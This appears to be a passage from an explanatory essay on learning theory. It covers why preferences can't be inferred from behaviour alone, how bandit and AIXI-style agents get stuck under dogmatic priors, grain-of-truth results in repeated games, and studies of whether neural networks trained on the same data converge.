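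The fully rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, can each fit anyone's behaviour. In the rational account, the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. In the anti-rational account, the reward is −1 for what the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. In the indifferent account, all rewards are 0 and the planner produces the person's behaviour directly.

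The reversed account illustrates another trick, which works for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. If we flip the sign of every reward and change the planner to treat each reward as if it had the opposite sign, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem shows that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. They combine this with an earlier result that whatever a machine does when it doesn't know which reward to pursue, for some reward function it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

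### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a prior favouring short descriptions doesn't rule out the anti-rational Nadia, even though she looks contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, much as Solomonoff's prior does.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Nadia would do is a million bits long. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any account of her into such a program, so no account can be much shorter than a million bits. The degenerate accounts are only slightly longer than this minimum. For example, the fully rational one is the million-bit program plus perhaps a hundred bits of instructions that give a reward of 1 for whatever the program does and choose the action with the highest reward.

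The argument so far shows only that the degenerate accounts are close to the shortest. The weak-willed account could in principle be just as short. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is longer, but they call this a conjecture because "reasonable account" has no formal definition. They argue that a reasonable account must specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account must specify how much of each price was a mistake. Complete knowledge of behaviour doesn't settle that, and cultures and individuals differ in what they judge rational. If these judgements add a thousand bits, the prior odds against the reasonable account are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, and no behaviour can change those odds.

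The reversed account needs no conjecture. It differs from the original by two changes of sign, so it is only a few bits longer or shorter. A difference of ten bits would still mean odds of about a thousand to one in favor of the shorter account, but which account is shorter depends on the programming language. If a learner relied on simplicity, a technical choice that has nothing to do with Nadia would decide whether it thought she wants to run or to avoid running.

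Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising long running times doesn't remove the degenerate accounts. Requiring a simple reward favours the indifferent account, and requiring a simple planner favours the rational and anti-rational ones. The reasonable account is the shortest in some contrived programming languages, but choosing such a language requires already knowing that account.

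### Would more kinds of evidence help?

The observer in the theorem already knows what Nadia would do in every situation, so watching her in new places adds nothing, though looking inside her head might. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had that hand. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite rewards could explain why. She may want Bob's money and think he probably doesn't have the hand, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and think his confidence means he does.

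If Alice were a program, we could tell the two versions of her apart by reading the code. One version calls if her cards give her more than an even chance of winning. The other calls if Bob's behaviour suggests that her chance is below one half. But whoever reads the code has to know that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out what each pattern of activity represents, which also requires assumptions.

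An observer can also intervene and see what happens. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that sees which slot machines a user plays but not whether they pay out. A user who fails to notice half the wins on a machine that pays out 80% of the time acts exactly like an unbiased user of a machine that pays out 40% of the time, so the observer can do no better than guess which user it is watching.

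If the observer forces a run of losses, an unbiased user gives up, but a user who has come to trust the machine and has a strong enough confirmation bias keeps playing because they mistake losses for wins. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the biased user already trusts the machine enough, a long enough run can tell the two apart with as little error as desired. Forced losses don't identify the user who misses half of the wins, because that user notices losses as well as anyone. The test works for confirmation bias because the observer already has a model of how that bias works.

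### The assumptions people share

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Since the no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a sensible goal and a sensible way to pursue it. Two strangers who both conclude that Nadia is weak-willed agree because they start with similar assumptions. An AI with different assumptions could watch the same mornings, predict the next one equally well, and reach a different conclusion about her.

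The assumption can be simple. Suppose a learner watches someone choose tea about 80% of the time and coffee the rest. The learner starts with even odds on which drink the person prefers, and odds of 1,000 to 1 that people choose what they prefer 80% of the time rather than 20%. The data soon rule out the combinations that predict mostly coffee. The remaining possibilities are that the person likes tea and usually chooses it, or likes coffee but usually chooses tea. Both predict 80% tea, so the odds between them stay at 1,000 to 1, and the learner remains 99.9% sure that the person likes tea.

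That is enough confidence to choose someone's drink, but all of it comes from the starting assumption, and observing a million more cups would not add to it. A learner that started with the opposite assumption would be 99.9% sure that the person likes coffee. It would serve a different drink, even though the two learners would always make the same forecasts.

Practical systems exclude the degenerate accounts by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The method assumed that people's route choices broadly reflect what they want, which excluded the possibility that drivers prefer heavy traffic but choose routes badly.

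A more realistic danger is that the assumed planner is roughly right but misses a systematic error. Suppose a learner is certain that people do what they want 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each morning that Nadia sleeps in multiplies the learner's odds that she prefers sleep by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so ten mornings multiply the odds by about a million. If she actually prefers to get up, more data make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. A learner that can revise its planner freely can correct this error, but it can also move towards the degenerate accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a compromise where the learner starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit people's systematic errors.

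The learner could ask Nadia whether she wants to run. Her answer would help if the learner already assumed that people usually know and report what they want. Without that assumption, her answer is just more behaviour to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

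## What if each learner's actions decide what it sees?

The merging theorems compare learners who watch the same stream of data. This assumption suits learners who only observe, such as people forecasting coin flips, because their forecasts don't affect the coin. But a learner that acts sees only the results of its own actions. Two such learners with different priors may act differently, see different data and never come to agree, even if neither rules out anything that the other thinks possible.

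### An arm that one learner never pulls

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. Suppose two learners know that the first arm always pays 0.5. They also know that the second arm pays either 0.8 every time or nothing every time, but not which. Each learner pulls the arm with the higher expected payment on the next pull, ignoring later pulls. The bold learner starts with a probability of 0.9 that the second arm pays 0.8, and the cautious learner starts with 0.3. The second arm does in fact pay 0.8.

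| | Bold learner | Cautious learner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment from the second arm | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Arm it pulls | Second | First |
| Probability of the good case after one pull | 1 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the good case after a million pulls | 1 | 0.3 |

The first arm pays 0.5 whether the second is good or bad, so the likelihood ratio between the two cases stays at 1 for the cautious learner. After a million pulls, it has missed 300,000 in payments, although it forecast its own payments correctly every time. This doesn't contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If the cautious learner could watch the bold one, they would agree after a single pull.

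A more patient learner has a better reason to try the second arm, because it can use the result on every later pull. If its discount factor is 0.9, so that each payment counts 90% as much as the one before, it tries the second arm when it gives the good case a probability above 14%. The threshold for a one-step learner is 62.5%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 1.6%. The cautious learner would then explore, but some learners would still start below the threshold.

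A learner may also explore at first and then stop too soon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe a learner with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The learner assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0 and spreads the rest over the steps at which the reward could change to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action at the very start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the learner takes the safe action forever and won't find out if the risky action starts giving 1 at step 1,000.

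### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's prediction method to choosing actions. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No program can compute AIXI exactly, but theorists have used it as a standard for what an intelligent agent should do.

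Changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes for a learner that just predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy (a rule that gives an action for every possible history), they constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as AIXI's expected reward from following it stays above some tiny amount.

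The construction starts with AIXI's ordinary prior and a policy, such as "always pull the first arm". It then adds an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent deviates, its reward in the added environment is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small.

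With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobeying leads to hell. Disobeying earns nothing if that is true and at most 1 if it isn't, so

value of disobeying ≤ 0.01 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.0099

The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.

Experience can't weaken the agent's fear of hell while it obeys. The added environment and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the added environment keeps its 99% weight. The agent could test its belief only by disobeying, which the belief stops it from doing. This happens even though the dogmatic prior gives positive weight to every environment that the ordinary prior allows.

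The change of prior can be small by the usual measure. Leike and Hutter calculate that, with ε = 0.01, a program for the ordinary reference machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Those 7 bits allow at most 7 more wrong guesses by a learner that only observes, but they can make AIXI follow a bad policy forever.

Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. Dogmatic AIXI then scores 1/3, worse than the 1/2 it would score by guessing randomly, even though its rewards show it what every bit was. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this. When the policy requires a guess that the agent knows is wrong, the agent expects almost no reward for obeying, so it has nothing to lose by disobeying.

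These results undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. One such claim relies on Legg–Hutter intelligence, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior like AIXI's. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. But if AIXI is given a dogmatic prior and the measure's prior stays the same, its score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. And any computable policy, even "do nothing", gets a nearly perfect score under some choice of the measure's prior.

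AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. If two policies choose different actions at some point, there is a computable environment that gives the first policy a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the second a reward of 0.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of reference machine. They considered the machines behind dogmatic priors unnatural, but knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

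### Thompson sampling

An agent can avoid getting stuck by exploring more than its own expected rewards justify. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does this by acting on randomly chosen hypotheses. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior.
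2. Follow the best policy for that environment, for long enough to cover most of the future reward that the agent cares about.
3. Update the posterior and draw again.

With this method, the cautious learner would act as if the second arm were good on 30% of its draws. The chance that it still hadn't tried the arm after ten draws would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An agent with the dogmatic prior would ignore its belief that disobedience leads to hell on about one draw in a hundred, and the first reward it earned by disobeying would refute that belief.

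Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that in every environment to which the agent's prior gives positive weight, the expected gap between what the agent will earn and the most it could earn from its current position goes to zero. The true environment never loses all its posterior weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what the best policy achieves. If another environment wrongly predicts a higher reward, the agent eventually draws that one too and discovers the error.

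The agent may still keep making serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. In one of the paper's examples, a profitable route may open at some unknown time. The agent has to keep checking the route forever, and loses a similar amount each time it is still closed. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to go to zero with probability one, which Thompson sampling does not achieve. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that does achieve it, if Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

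Two Thompson samplers with different priors will each come close to the best they can do from their current situations, but they may still disagree about actions they never test. Thompson sampling tries only policies that are best in some environment the agent considers possible, so it may leave some actions untested.

Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose a machine has one arm that gives a reward of 0.99 and a hundred others, of which one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps pulling the 0.99 arm. Compared with always pulling the best arm, it loses 0.01 per pull, or 1 over a hundred pulls. A Thompson sampler searches for the best arm and loses about 50 over the same period.

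### Mistakes that can't be undone

An agent caught in a trap, where every action is equally bad, counts as asymptotically optimal because it can do no better from there. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because they might contain treasure. If the environment always lets the agent recover, and the agent's discounting meets mild conditions, its average loss per step, relative to the policy that was best from the start, goes to zero. Without recovery, its total loss can keep growing in proportion to time.

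Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result about this danger, assuming that the agent can't reach a state with nearly perfect rewards forever. With probability one, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means so limited that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.

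The proof first shows that the agent must try every behaviour infinitely often. For any behaviour, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives perfect rewards forever after one more try. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment therefore can't stop trying that behaviour. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling has the same result.

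One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. By the same reasoning, AIXI's refusal to explore can be sensible. A learner may keep its prior's mistakes if it explores too little, but it may not survive the exploration needed to correct them all.

Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise called Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor. They note that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without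 recognising the danger.

### When learners are part of each other's environment

Learning is harder still when the environment contains other learners, as in the infinitely repeated games that prompted much of the work on merging. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that players who know their own payoffs but not their opponents' strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen. This compatibility is guaranteed if each player gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, a condition known as a grain of truth.

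In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of strategies for the repeated game. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies will want to use one too. Each player's strategy is therefore among those the other considers possible, and the two end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

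The condition fails if the set also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, because the best response to the enlarged set is outside it. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian player usually needs more computing power than the strategies it is trying to predict. For example, if two players both consider every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, each may choose a strategy that no such program can follow, so the other will have given it zero probability.

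Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense and the players respond optimally to those beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A rational player chooses at random only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected payoff. Tiny random changes to the payoffs almost always break such ties, so the players stop randomising. Then either they fail to predict each other or one misses a chance to exploit the other.

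### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies with a grain of truth by giving all players access to a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. This one takes a program and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above or below p. The program can also consult the oracle, so players can reason about players who are reasoning about them.

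Such questions can lead to a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability equals p exactly. Here it gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and neither answer is wrong.

With the oracle's help, programs can follow a set of strategies that includes every computable one. The set also includes best responses to beliefs spread over the whole set, so players with such beliefs give one another's strategies positive probability. The oracle also avoids Foster and Young's obstacle, because it can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate at least one of them with answers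 that converge to the right ones, although nobody can tell how close the approximations are at any given time.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to games with more than two actions and supplies a proof that the 2016 paper lacked. If Bayesian players know which repeated game they are playing and have suitable priors over these strategies, their play almost surely becomes close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

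Bayesian players who don't know the game can fail to learn to play well, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players with dogmatic priors repeatedly play matching pennies. The first, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could also win every round, by repeating tails, tails, heads. Both can learn to predict their own rewards accurately, but neither changes strategy, because each believes that a change would bring zero reward forever. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even if they don't know at first that they have opponents.

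The solution requires all players to use the same reflective oracle, but many exist and they can give different answers. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects that the players must all make the same arbitrary choice from an enormous range. Wyeth and colleagues also find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. Like absolute continuity, a shared oracle is something the learners must have in common before they start. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests avoiding the problem by using partial models, which predict some things and leave others open, as Newton's laws predict the path of a falling object but not tomorrow's weather.

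### Predicting others without sharing their goals

In a Nash equilibrium, players may agree on every forecast and still want opposite results. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Both then expect the coins to match half the time, but one wants them to match and the other doesn't. Kalai and Lehrer's players don't need to learn each other's payoffs, because they only have to predict what the others will do.

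Learners may still disagree about situations that never arise. Leike and colleagues point out that players in an unknown game typically don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Two players who always cooperate can therefore keep different beliefs about how the other would respond to a defection.

Players' actions also depend on how they reason about their own choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies embedded Bayesian agents, which treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about how similar agents, such as other AI systems built from the same base model, will act.

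In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Under the usual analysis, the agent should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. An embedded agent reasons that the copy will probably make the same choice. If it gives this a probability of q, the payoffs above give an expected payoff of 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting. It therefore cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

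Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a new kind of equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This can produce cooperation that the usual analysis rules out, but the agents' goals stay the same, and each twin cooperates only because it expects a higher payoff for itself.

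## Do neural networks trained on the same data end up the same?

The learners in the theorems are idealised, but some people who train real neural networks expect those to agree too. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, James Betker reported in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that pretty much every model with enough weights "converges to the same point" when trained for long enough on the same dataset. He concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that the architecture, the optimiser and the other settings only affect how efficiently training reaches that behaviour.

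If Betker is right, a developer who chooses the data well can largely ignore the starting point. His post contains no measurements, but other researchers have tested several versions of the claim. Their tests compare networks' predictions on familiar material, their responses to unfamiliar material, or what happens inside them.

### Image generators

Betker's own examples were image generators. A diffusion model, one common kind, starts from random noise and uses a denoiser to remove it step by step until a picture remains. The denoiser is a neural network that has learned to recover clean pictures from noisy ones. If two diffusion models start from the same noise and add no more randomness, researchers can compare their pictures one by one.

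Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared diffusion models with different architectures and training methods, all trained on a standard collection of small photographs. Given the same noise, the models produced nearly identical pictures. They agreed both when the dataset was small enough for the networks to memorise, returning the same training pictures, and when it was large, producing the same new pictures. GANs and VAEs, two other kinds of image generator, rarely agreed in this way, so sharing a dataset is not enough by itself, even for image generators.

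Networks can end up similar even when they train on different pictures. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026), two architectures learned from separate halves of a collection of faces, with 30,000 pictures in each half. Models trained on different halves still turned the same noise into similar faces, which resembled each other more than any training picture. Much of the agreement came from simple statistics that the two halves shared, the average picture and the correlations between pixels. Models trained on halves with different statistics agreed much less.

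Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, found the opposite with a smaller dataset. They trained variants of one popular architecture on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started them all from the same noise.

| Version of the network | Pictures it produced |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers (which let later layers take in a wider area) | Fairly realistic new faces |
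| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training pictures |
| Two pooling layers | Distorted faces |
| Fewer features computed at each point | Blurred faces |
| Opposite edges of the picture treated as joined | Faces with features in the wrong places |

A denoiser that did its training task perfectly would only reproduce the training pictures. A diffusion model can therefore produce new pictures only because its denoiser makes errors, and the architecture determines which errors it makes. Levine and Weiss prove this for simple cases. A linear denoiser, for example, can learn only the average of its data and the correlations within it. Levine and Weiss built one dataset with two clusters of points and another with three, and gave both the same average and correlations. Linear denoisers trained on the two datasets generated the same single cloud of points. So different data can also lead to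 the same behaviour if the architecture can't capture the difference.

The two sets of results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues found agreement on new pictures only with much more data, and they compared architectures already in use because they work well, while Levine and Weiss deliberately included some that work badly.

### Language models that differ only in their random seed

The smallest change a developer can make to a training run is to change its random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much this changes a language model's predictions. They used *PolyPythias* (2025), a public collection of small language models with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million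 weights. They compared five runs at each size.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fehlauer and colleagues calculated the relative entropy (also known as KL divergence) between two runs' probabilities at each of 4,662 places in a text, then averaged over places and pairs of runs. The result is zero if the runs always make the same predictions. It went through four phases:

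| Training steps | What the networks were learning | Disagreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little: all tokens still had about the same probability | Almost constant |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Fell sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rose sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to make better use of longer passages | Fell slowly in the larger models and barely changed in the smallest |

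The networks' predictions improved throughout, even while the runs were diverging. For example, suppose four words could come next, with true probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. At first, two networks both give each word 25%, so their disagreement is 0, and the relative entropy of the truth from each is 0.45. Later, one gives the words 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the other gives them 60%, 5%, 10% and 25%. The relative entropy of the truth from each falls to 0.09, but the disagreement between the networks rises to 0.32.

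Runs of the smallest models disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Runs of the larger models converged again after diverging, and the larger the models, the faster they did so. The runs agreed most on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the" and "she", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start.

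Betker's claim requires enough weights and enough training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied the effects of both. They measured how far the predictions of several similar models lie from the models' pooled prediction, and found that this disagreement shrinks with the number of weights N according to a power law:

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

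The exponent γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the family of models. For the Pythia models, it was 0.138, so a model with ten times as many weights has about 27% less disagreement between runs, and halving the disagreement takes about 150 times as many weights. The errors common to all runs seem to shrink faster, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the remaining error as models get larger.

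More training data did even less to reduce disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models to predict text one character at a time, using different amounts of text. Once a model had seen about 25 characters per weight, further text hardly changed the disagreement, whereas the sceptic and the optimist kept getting closer as they saw more flips of their coin. Fehlauer and colleagues did see a slow return to agreement, but data alone may not explain it, because the size of the training steps also changes during a Pythia run. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider such runs unreliable for measuring the effect of more data.

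The runs disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs. They disagreed less if they had shared part of their training. If two runs share the first half and then see the remaining data in different orders, the fitted law predicts 63% less disagreement than between independent runs. Runs with different initial weights disagreed only about 4% more when the order of their data also differed.

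### Different architectures on the same text

Language models with different architectures can make very similar predictions after training on the same text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared a transformer, the standard design for language models, with Mamba and RWKV. A transformer can use every earlier token directly, while Mamba and RWKV keep a running summary of fixed size. The researchers trained six copies of each architecture, with different seeds, on the same text in the same order. They then recorded the logarithm of the probability that each copy gave to tens of thousands of words in new sentences. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, these values had a correlation of at least 0.93 between any two copies, whether or not they shared an architecture.

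Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to the surrounding text. All three architectures can pick these up, so the agreement isn't surprising. Models can also differ despite a high correlation. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that if two models predict words purely by how common they are, but one is much more confident, their correlation is nearly perfect even though their probabilities differ.

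*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) includes a comparison of much larger models. NVIDIA had trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a mixture of the two, each with about 8 billion weights and reportedly on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Even after that much training, the architecture had a small but consistent effect on the predictions. The gap between the transformer's and the Mamba-2 model's average error was 0.018 smaller where a run of 16 tokens repeated than where a single token did, which corresponds to a change of about 1.8% in the probability given to the right token.

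Different runs can also share mistakes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests nine Pythia runs with different seeds, data orders or initial weights on sentences in which one name occurs twice. Partway through training, all nine went through a stage where they chose the wrong name more often than chance. At its lowest, their accuracy averaged 28%, but it was 15% in one run and 36% in another. The shared data and architecture seem to have caused this stage, while differences between the runs affected how far accuracy fell.

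### Inputs unlike the training data

Developers usually test a network on new examples of the same kind as its training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how little such a test can reveal. They trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs began with the same pretrained network, and they differed only in the random initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

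Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the same words appear will answer that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some runs had learned to use grammar and others had learned a shortcut, because almost none of the training examples favored one over the other.

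D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training task is underspecified if several solutions do equally well on it but behave differently elsewhere.

The choice of data can determine whether the random seed matters. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules work for a statement like "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", because both move "will". For "The dog that can swim will bark", the second rule correctly gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", but the first gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

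The questions in the training data never distinguished between the rules. However, the networks also practised copying statements, and Qin and colleagues varied which statements these were. They trained 50 networks with different seeds on each version of the data. Every network scored 100% on familiar kinds of question. On statements that separate the rules, the results depended on the copying exercise:

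- If no copied statement had a clause in the middle, as in "The dog that can swim will bark", all 50 networks failed to learn the correct rule.
- If all the copied statements had one, the networks strongly favoured the correct rule.
- If the copied statements were a mixture, the seed often decided. The runs that settled down scored either about 100% or about 0%, and others kept switching between the rules during training.

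*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines the same two-peaked pattern with 80 seeds for each combination of network size and data mixture. When scores have two peaks, an average over seeds is misleading, because it may be 50% even if no network scores near 50%.

These results partly support Betker. Data that the networks only had to copy determined how most of them would form unfamiliar questions. But when the data contained conflicting evidence, small random differences in their starting points led networks to learn opposite rules, just as a Bayesian learner's prior matters most when the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

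Seeds don't always matter this much. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests whether language models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, with three seeds for each of 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. In the median combination, the best and worst seeds differed by 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about one percentage point of accuracy when the models do well. In a tenth of combinations, the gap was at least 0.16, or about eight points.

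Networks that give the same answers can work them out differently. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) identifies two methods that transformers learn for keeping track of a changing situation, such as the order of objects after a series of swaps. The architecture and the initial weights affected which method a network learned more than the model's size did. Networks with the GPT-2 architecture split about evenly between the methods. Those with the Pythia architecture tended to learn one method if they had been pretrained on text, and the other if they started from random weights.

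### Do networks represent their inputs in the same way?

Each layer of a neural network turns a picture or sentence into a long list of numbers called a representation. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks become more capable. They argued that this happens even when one network learns from pictures and another from text, because both are learning about the same world. Unlike Betker's claim, their hypothesis doesn't require the networks to share a dataset.

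Two networks' lists of numbers don't share coordinates, so researchers compare the relationships between inputs instead. A local measure takes each input's nearest neighbours, say the ten most similar inputs, and counts how many are the same in both networks. A global measure compares the similarities among all the inputs. The most common global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives a score between 0 and 1.

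Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on such measures even if their representations have nothing in common. One reason is that wider networks have more numbers in each representation, and chance similarity on a global measure grows with the width divided by the number of inputs. The other reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

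To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a train, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled inputs normally produce. After this correction, the growth of global similarity with model size largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not about the exact distances to them. The neighbour measure has a low and predictable chance level that doesn't depend on the width of the networks. With ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, it is 1%. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

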